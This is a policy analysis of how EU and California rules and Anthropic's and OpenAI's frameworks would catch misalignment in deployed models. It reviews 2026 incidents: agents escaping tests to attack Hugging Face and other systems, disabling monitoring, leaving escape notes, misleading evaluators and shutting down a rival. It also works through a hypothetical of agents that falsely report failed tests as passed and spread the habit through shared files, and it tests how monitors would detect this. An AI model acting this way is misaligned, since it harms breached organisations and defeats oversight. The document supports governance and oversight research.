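For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI's framework repeats the Code's general test for updating a Model Report. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The Code also lists changed propensities and near misses. These grounds still apply because OpenAI's list only gives examples, but an employee who consulted the framework about a slow change in behaviour would find no similar case there.

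At the six-monthly check, the Code lets a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Its version therefore leaves out propensities and affordances, and allows small changes in capabilities. If a released model's agents picked up a dangerous habit from each other's notes but gained no new abilities, the Code would probably require an update, while OpenAI's version would not.

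OpenAI may still comply with the Code. The public document is a summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU, and the full text may follow the Code more closely. A signatory also can't reduce its commitments by paraphrasing them. But the summary is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California can hold OpenAI only to the weaker wording.

OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations between full assessments, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. Evidence from deployment, including a shift in behaviour, would count. The Code requires these lighter evaluations.

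### Who decides and who learns of it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then share the decision, the report and the internal criticism of it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

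At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a nearly complete version. Many of them could therefore notice if the public version left out something important. They can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. The policy contains no promise to notify a government.

OpenAI's framework is more closely tied to the authorities. OpenAI has an internal plan for detecting and investigating safety incidents, and it then analyses whether it must report them. It can learn of a possible incident from staff, users, automated monitoring, regulators or the press. The plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does, so OpenAI may investigate misalignment that it never has to report.

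The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary legally responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk there. It is unclear from the framework who would decide that a released model needs a new assessment. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee once it had finished its own review. So evidence from a model's conduct can reach the board, at least after an event of that size.

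### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Code's reassessment duty binds Google and xAI, which both signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, so only the AI Act's general duties on systemic risk apply to it.

SB 53 applies to all three developers if they meet its thresholds for training and revenue, as Google and Meta very likely do. Their frameworks must then cover one form of misalignment, in which models used internally circumvent oversight, but needn't promise a reassessment when a released model's behaviour changes. The 2025 evaluation of frameworks discussed earlier found that Google DeepMind's framework was unclear about how the company would respond to risks discovered after deployment.

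### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, so one that violates its framework can face a civil penalty. The Code requires signatories to adopt a framework with specified contents and give it to the AI Office.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company could write if it started from these rules. METR drafted it for an imaginary developer, mainly from the Code, and does not present it as a recommendation. The example defines tiers for each risk, sets out the safeguards each tier needs and how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimates when the company will reach higher tiers.

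It also commits the developer to a full assessment whenever there are material changes to a model's "capabilities", "propensities, configurations, affordances" or the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risk. The reference to assumptions would cover a model found to have been misaligned all along, and "configurations" would plausibly cover a new shared memory. A large developer that copied this sentence into its Californian framework would take on a reassessment duty that the state's legislation does not itself impose.

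Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their best-known policy separate from the document that SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, not its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. So if Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, California probably couldn't penalise it for breaking its framework unless the compliance document includes the same deadline.

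The state could argue that any policy for managing catastrophic risk is a framework, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI slightly strengthens that argument by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". Still, a company that has clearly designated one document as its framework has a good defense. The ban on misleading statements is a better basis for action over the voluntary documents, because it covers what a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk. It would not cover a promise that the company made in good faith and later failed to keep.

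This separation is sensible because Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the risks it considers most important, and a text that also had to satisfy every statute would be longer and more cautious. But SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking commitments, not for omitting optional ones, so lawyers drafting the binding document have an incentive to write "may" and "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework uses both terms often. Some of that vagueness may reflect immature science more than legal caution, since there is no settled method for measuring loss of control.

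### Frameworks that change quickly

How firmly a framework binds its developer also depends on the procedure for changing it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, but two altered the rules on extra analyses and on how recent a Risk Report must be. Anthropic's board must approve every change, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

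The February version made the largest change. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in narrower cases, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

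Anthropic has also clarified that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on general release doesn't by itself limit internal use, where Anthropic expects dangerous misalignment to matter first.

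OpenAI is changing its voluntary framework more thoroughly. The version it was using in summer 2026 dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that version, with clearer guidance on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses severe risks. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published a finished replacement by early December.

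OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. The company had already made one new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. A trigger based on evidence from use cannot work without monitoring, so mandatory monitoring may do more to reveal misalignment than any new wording in the framework.

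OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The May text of the Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

### Redwood's review of the risk reports

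Frameworks set out what a company has promised to assess. Finding out whether companies consider change during deployment requires reading the assessments themselves, as Redwood Research did in May 2026 for documents from five developers.

| Developer | Document | Treatment of loss of control | Treatment of spread during deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos risk report | Overall assessment with separate risk pathways | A section of its own, but no mention in the overall conclusions |
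| Meta | Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report | Overall assessment | None |
| OpenAI | GPT 5.5 system card | Useful evidence, for example on monitoring, but no substantive analysis | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis | None |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis | None |

The comparison is a little uneven because a system card or model card describes a model and its test results at release, while a risk report is supposed to argue that the overall risk is acceptable. Companies may also discuss spread in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office, which the public doesn't see. Google DeepMind has acknowledged a related concern, "goal drift", in a separate paper on its general approach to safety. None of this gives outsiders an argument they could check about a particular deployed model.

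Anthropic (2026) first published the Mythos report on 7 April. Section 5.5.3 discusses what limits the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. Redwood thinks this analysis is largely good, but is concerned that Anthropic may neglect the problem in future because no later section refers to the analysis, including the overall assessments of alignment and risk.

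The report's structure supports this complaint. Anthropic lists six pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe:

- broadly underperforming on safety research
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
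- running a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company

Two of these describe misalignment passing to later models. None describes it passing between instances of the same model during ordinary work.

### Anthropic's reason and Redwood's reply

Anthropic thought misalignment was unlikely to spread through the deployment of Mythos because the model was not good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. It conceded that the model could find ways around its security by planning outside its monitoring, but called this "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed by Mythos Preview".

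Redwood largely agrees about Mythos, but objects to applying the same argument to later models. The argument relies on models lacking planning, stealth, reliability and hacking skill, which developers expect to improve, so it will soon stop holding. Anthropic would then need to show that its controls would stop spread, or that its models' motives are stable enough to keep spread from starting. Redwood suggests security measures aimed at spread, tests designed to provoke it, continual auditing, and training that gives models a steadier character.

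Anthropic's own policy is consistent with this. While the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, the safety case can rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case should also draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about models' propensities. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when these additions become necessary.

Redwood also considers a defence that Anthropic could use later. A model doesn't plan in advance when to become misaligned, so its first attempts to spread an aim should come at roughly random moments. Many would be clumsy or badly timed, and monitoring would catch some before one succeeded.

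This argument is reasonable for careless behaviour, but Redwood doubts that it holds for a model with an ambitious aim. Such a model might wait for a good opportunity, so its attempts could concentrate where they were most likely to work. Blocking early attempts would not rule out a later success. Redwood also notes that an instance that cares only about its current task has no later opportunity to wait for, and might take more risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so they resemble this kind of instance more than a model that waits.

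The defence also assumes that attempts are recognisable. A monitor wouldn't flag an agent for writing a bad habit into a shared file as friendly advice, and Anthropic's argument about long-term planning doesn't apply to that behaviour either.

### Two proposals

Redwood's first proposal is for Anthropic to add a separate risk pathway for misalignment that spreads to other instances during deployment. The closest existing pathway is persistent unauthorised deployment, but misalignment can spread without such a deployment. Redwood also thinks the mitigating factors Anthropic lists for that pathway are weak.

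Anthropic assesses its pathways one by one, so a separate pathway for spread would require it to describe how spread could happen with its actual tools and memory systems, say what would stop it, and estimate the remaining risk. For agents that share notes, it would have to know who can write to the shared memory, how many sessions read it, and whether anything screens it, which a paragraph about the model's general competence would not cover.

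In the other proposal, Redwood asks Anthropic to discuss in its overall conclusion whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment, instead of assuming that its initial motivations are representative. To show stability, Anthropic would need results from at least two dates.

The proposals work best together. If Anthropic added only a new pathway, it could still conclude from tests at release that the risk was low. A stability assessment alone might show that behaviour had changed, but not how the change reached other instances. The stability assessment is probably more useful for mild misalignment, because it works even if no one foresaw the route.

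In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that recognises the same test in March and in September may behave well both times while its behaviour in real use gets worse. Developers would then need records of real use as well as repeated tests. Anthropic accepted that these records have a similar problem, since models may also understand better than it thinks when and how it monitors them.

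### Has the gap closed?

The Mythos report covered one model. Anthropic had published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026, and it published the second on 14 August, three months after Redwood's review. In the second report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

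The evidence came from controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of test environments. When it shared a workspace with other agents and competed with them for resources, it shut down a rival. The higher rating shows that a regular report can change a company's official conclusion without any serious incident. But the rating reflects Anthropic's findings about newer models, not a measured change in a model already in use.

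Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than the Mythos report by addressing context-dependent misalignment, which tests can easily miss, in its central argument. That argument is a chain of eight claims, one of which is that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment of this kind is low. Anthropic also lists among the limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

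However, none of the eight claims mentions misalignment spreading between instances, which is easy to overlook because of how Anthropic divides the problem. It argues separately that misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that misalignment limited to certain contexts would do little harm. But limited misalignment could become general by spreading after Anthropic has made both judgments. Anthropic supports its claim about general misalignment with experience of earlier models, two arguments about training, and its alignment assessment. Of these, only the experience of earlier models could provide much evidence about change during deployment, and Redwood considers this continuity argument weaker with each gain in capability.

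Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. That depends on whether the list of pathways is complete, which Redwood's first proposal addressed. Since May, Anthropic has taken context-dependent misalignment more seriously in the structure of its argument, but it has not adopted either proposal as a distinct part of the report.

The report also discloses an instance in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards against a trait passing undetected from one agent to another, so gaps in it weaken any conclusion that the trait has not spread.

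The misalignment section has had a limited outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the underlying records, which an outsider would need to find a trend that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. The reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its review of their text.

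There is less evidence that the gap has closed for the other developers. Redwood reviewed documents for GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1, so its findings may not apply to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 also falls outside the period that Anthropic's August report covers. A new system card could fill the gap only by discussing how the model's behaviour may change in use, not by adding more pre-release tests.

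Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and may face closer scrutiny. In November, Anthropic activated part of its policy and changed its stock market filing to say that it "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays other organisations' accounts. Under the policy, any Risk Report that covers a model past that threshold and has significant redactions must go to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer would see almost everything and could publish criticism without Anthropic's approval, including of a report that still assumed a model's motives do not change after deployment.

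## What was reported in the cases of 2026, to whom and how fast?

Most of the misaligned behaviour that developers disclosed in 2026 came from models being tested or used inside the company, rather than from products released to customers. In several cases the developer learned of the behaviour weeks or months after it happened. Legal deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they did not shorten that delay.

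The table gives dates for the four cases with the clearest public record. The number of days is a range where accounts give only the month of the behaviour.

| Case | Models | Behaviour | Developer learned of it | First dated disclosure | Days from behaviour to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | One released and one internal, both under test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 10 |
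| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Under test | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | Apparently under test | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 72–101 |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems | Unclear | May | Unclear | 11 September, by outside researchers | 103–133 |

### The attack on Hugging Face

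Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a security disclosure on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered the attack on 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI announced it the next day.

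The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit in November, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only from the victim, Hugging Face. California treats this as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* gives 9 July, perhaps because an agent first reached the internet that day. The independent investigators give 11 July, which fits better with the two and a half days that California alleges. Counting from 9 July would add two days to each gap.

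OpenAI notified the European Commission quickly. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, OpenAI gave notice within about a day of identifying its agents. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July, or 21 July if OpenAI had reason to suspect its models as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

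The notification was probably a formal serious-incident report, although Regnier gave no details. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contrasts it with the RubyGems incident, for which OpenAI had sent no formal report. The law may not have required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission also had no power to fine OpenAI for not reporting in July, since it could enforce these rules only from 2 August.

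OpenAI notified a European regulator of the attack, but the incident law of its home state, California, seems not to have covered it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported on 9 September that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI may still have filed a report voluntarily, but the public normally can't see such reports.

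One reason is that the damage was limited. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected, according to Hardwareluxx.

A coalition of 15 states described possible warning signs in a letter to OpenAI on 4 August (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The states quoted press accounts of an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and an account of earlier tests in which someone or something had disconnected the monitoring systems. These allegations rest largely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, OpenAI had evidence of a dangerous tendency before July. Leaving notes harms nobody, so it would not have started a reporting deadline, but under the Code it could have been a reason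 to reassess similar models already on the market.

The states were less accurate about the model itself. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but the experimental model was a different one that OpenAI described on 21 July as a "prerelease model" being tested internally, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

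### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 past evaluation runs, apparently prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' live systems. The earliest was in April. Hardwareluxx reports that the models were supposed to work in secured test environments, but a configuration error gave them internet access. They got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, rather than through newly discovered flaws.

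The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). All three were under evaluation at the time, so the failures did not occur during customer use.

Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. EU officials said the company had informed the Commission beforehand, and that they would consider whether to follow up "more formally". It is unclear whether Anthropic's notice was a serious-incident report or a briefing. If the review began only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic needed at most nine days to search its records, tell the Commission and publish, and nearly all of the delay came before the review began.

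A smaller review could easily have missed these incidents. If each of the three was confined to a single run out of the 141,000, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had only about a 20% chance of including any of them.

Meta also found that its AI systems had broken into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### RubyGems and the German-language website

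In May, OpenAI's agents were active on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Outside researchers disclosed this on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report.

The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The missing report does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the rules. If its account is right, it may have had nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, its duty to report depends on whether the attempts succeeded and how serious the result was, because a failed attempt would be a near miss.

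Euractiv, like Bastians and Herbosch, suspects that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly. Euractiv also says OpenAI had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Hennis writes that OpenAI did report its agents' activity on a German wiki, which appears to be the same case. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed its report after mid-September. Earlier that month, the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, which may have encouraged a late filing.

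### The Australian health portal

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The behaviour therefore went unnoticed for between 32 and 91 days, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. This is the only case in which the public dates show a substantial delay after discovery. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had done, but an organisation whose computers an agent has entered needs to know before that analysis is complete, so that it can check for damage and close the security hole.

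The incident rules in the Code and SB 53 cover reports to authorities. They set no deadline for telling the victim, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may set one. The victim in this case was a government, but not the authority to which either set of rules requires reports.

California and OpenAI disagree about how serious the intrusion was. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and California cites the Australian case in reply. The severity depends largely on what data the agent reached, because aggregate statistics are much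 less sensitive than patients' records, even if both are non-public.

### Problems in internal use

OpenAI also paused an internally deployed long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time without help. The model was doing real work, so this case is closer than the July attack to one where misalignment might spread slowly.

A pause is not itself reportable under the Code or SB 53, but the behaviour behind it is if it meets one of their definitions of an incident. Even if it doesn't, the behaviour could be a reason under the Code to update the Model Report of a similar released model. The pause shows that a developer can respond to a model's conduct in use without waiting for harm.

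OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring also concerned internal use. A month later, according to the Associated Press, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both disclosures concern what models can do and how well people can oversee them. Neither involves a victim or an obvious start date, so a developer could not easily report them on an incident form.

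California then cited both in its suit. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that volunteering such findings is risky, which is a drawback of using disclosures as evidence. But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so staying silent is legally risky too.

### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information. Euronews reported this on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents at Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

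Questions about monitoring concern much more than the events of July. To answer them fully, a developer has to explain how it would notice a change in a model's behaviour. An incident report would cover this only as background to one event.

The Act distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision. Hardwareluxx notes that the form of these requests was not public, and that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The company gave prompt notice in July but has still faced a more formal inquiry.

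### California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's first announcement. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks.

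The complaint names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. NPR reports that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

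California's complaint does not include a separate claim under SB 53. Its caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the state's Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. SB 53's provisions are in a different part of the Business and Professions Code. They could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over unlawful practices, including violations of other statutes. But Reuters, NPR and the Associated Press mention no alleged violation of SB 53 in their accounts of the suit, and the state had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

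The older laws may suit California better than SB 53. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices in general. On public nuisance, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society, according to IBTimes UK. That argument lets the state consider many small risks together, even if no single incident has killed or injured anyone. It is also much vaguer than a statutory duty, so a developer could not easily have known in advance what it had to do.

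California seeks small penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million for one violation. A court could count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements, but the other remedies probably matter more. The state also wants court orders changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement).

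### What the figure of 80 means

California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company might record a loss of control when an agent exceeds its limits inside a test, even if the agent never touches anyone else's computers.

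Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in July that talk of "rogue" models and lost control obscures faulty reward functions in systems that were doing the task they had been given. Even if her explanation is right, a developer that meant its agents to stay inside a test environment still failed to keep them there.

California says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these cases. The Vanguard, citing CyberScoop, reports that the state's complaint describes the company's response to the subpoena as a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to Myrow.

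More broadly, OpenAI says the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned activity (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI also points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other developers is relevant to whether the suit is fair, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

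No court had ruled on any of this by late November. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring as a result of the suit. He said that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, but such investigations can take years.

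### How smaller events came to light

The smaller events became known mainly because people looked for them. Anthropic searched its old runs, outside researchers found the activity on RubyGems, and a state inquiry revealed the number of OpenAI's lost agents. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

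Developers can hold evidence of misbehaviour for months without noticing it. Küsters distinguishes between detecting misbehaviour in a single transcript and raising an alarm across millions of them. A person reading the right transcript may recognise the problem at once, but nobody reads most of them. In July, OpenAI lacked a kind of monitoring that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR.

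OpenAI has since lowered its own threshold for disclosure. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The policy could reveal events that mean little individually, which the legal definitions leave out. But it is voluntary and covers only what OpenAI notices.

What developers disclose about each event also matters. Anthropic gave both the number of incidents and the number of runs it had searched, so anyone can calculate a rate, and a second review done the same way would show whether that rate had risen. OpenAI did not give the number of runs behind its figure of 80. Unless it supplies that number and the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the escape rate rose over time or the company simply ran more agents.

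## Would these duties catch misalignment that spreads gradually?

Probably only the EU duty to update the Model Report would catch misalignment that spreads gradually, and it could be half a year before the AI Office learned of it. A hypothetical case shows why.

Suppose a developer releases an agent model that handles 10 million sessions a week, mostly programming and office work. Occasionally an agent reports success on a task it failed, for example by writing that a program passed all its tests when it did not. The agent also leaves a note in a shared project file, advising agents in later sessions to record such failures as passes. Some of them follow the advice and write similar notes. Customers copy files from each other, so the notes spread between companies.

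Agents misreport their work in 1 session in 100,000 at release, 1 in 10,000 in week 6 and 1 in 1,000 in week 12. No session injures anyone or leads to a security breach. If the growth is steady, the rate rises by about 47% a week, and the total reaches about 31,000 affected sessions by the end of week 12.

Milder versions of this may already exist. In a footnote to its post on spread, Redwood Research says that Greenblatt sometimes sees something similar but less extreme in his own work with Claude. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a LessWrong post, describes preliminary results in which leading models sometimes continued misaligned work that was already under way. It adds that companies rarely cover this in their risk reports, so a developer could easily release the invented model without testing for it.

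### When could the developer know?

If a share p of sessions contains the habit, a random session is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance when reviewers check 10,000 random sessions.

| | At release | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with the habit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
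| Affected sessions that week | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average number of cases in the sample | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of seeing at least one | About 10% | About 63% | Over 99.9% |

A single case in 10,000 sessions isn't enough to show that the behavior is spreading. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The behavior might be no more common than it was at release, or it might be more than fifty times as common as it was then.

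If the developer repeats the review every week, it will more likely than not find its first case by week 3. Showing that cases are increasing takes much longer. Over three successive four-week periods, the reviewers would find about 1, 4 and 17 cases. The rise from 1 to 4 is weak evidence, because an unchanged rate would produce a rise at least that large about one time in five. For the rise from 4 to 17, the chance is less than one in 200, so the developer could have good statistical evidence after about 12 weeks.

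An engineer who investigates the first case properly could discover the spread sooner. After finding one note, she can search other shared files for similar wording, and the files' histories may show when each note appeared. But the developer may have no right to read its customers' files, and some customers may have opted out of session review.

These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise the behaviour. A session in which an agent misreports failed work looks like a success, so reviewers have to check the work itself, for instance by running the tests again. At 15 minutes a session, that takes 2,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 60 people. If reviewers only read the agents' summaries, they might recognise one case in five, which would cut the chance of a sighting in week 6 from 63% to 18%.

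Software can check every session, but its false alarms can hide a gradual increase in misreports. Suppose an automated monitor catches 80% of the misreports and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest sessions. It raises about 10,080 alarms in the week of release, and only 80 of them are real. By week 6 the weekly total has risen by 7%, which the developer could easily mistake for noise. By week 12 it has reached about 18,000, an increase large enough that the developer would presumably investigate.

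### The same facts under each duty

In this example, reviewers see the first case in week 6 and the developer confirms the rise in week 12. The "typical" framework is a composite based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Under it, the developer commits to publishing a risk report every six months and making a new assessment when evidence undermines the old one.

| Duty | Does it apply? | When | Who learns of the habit | What remains a matter of judgement |
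|---|---|---|---|---|
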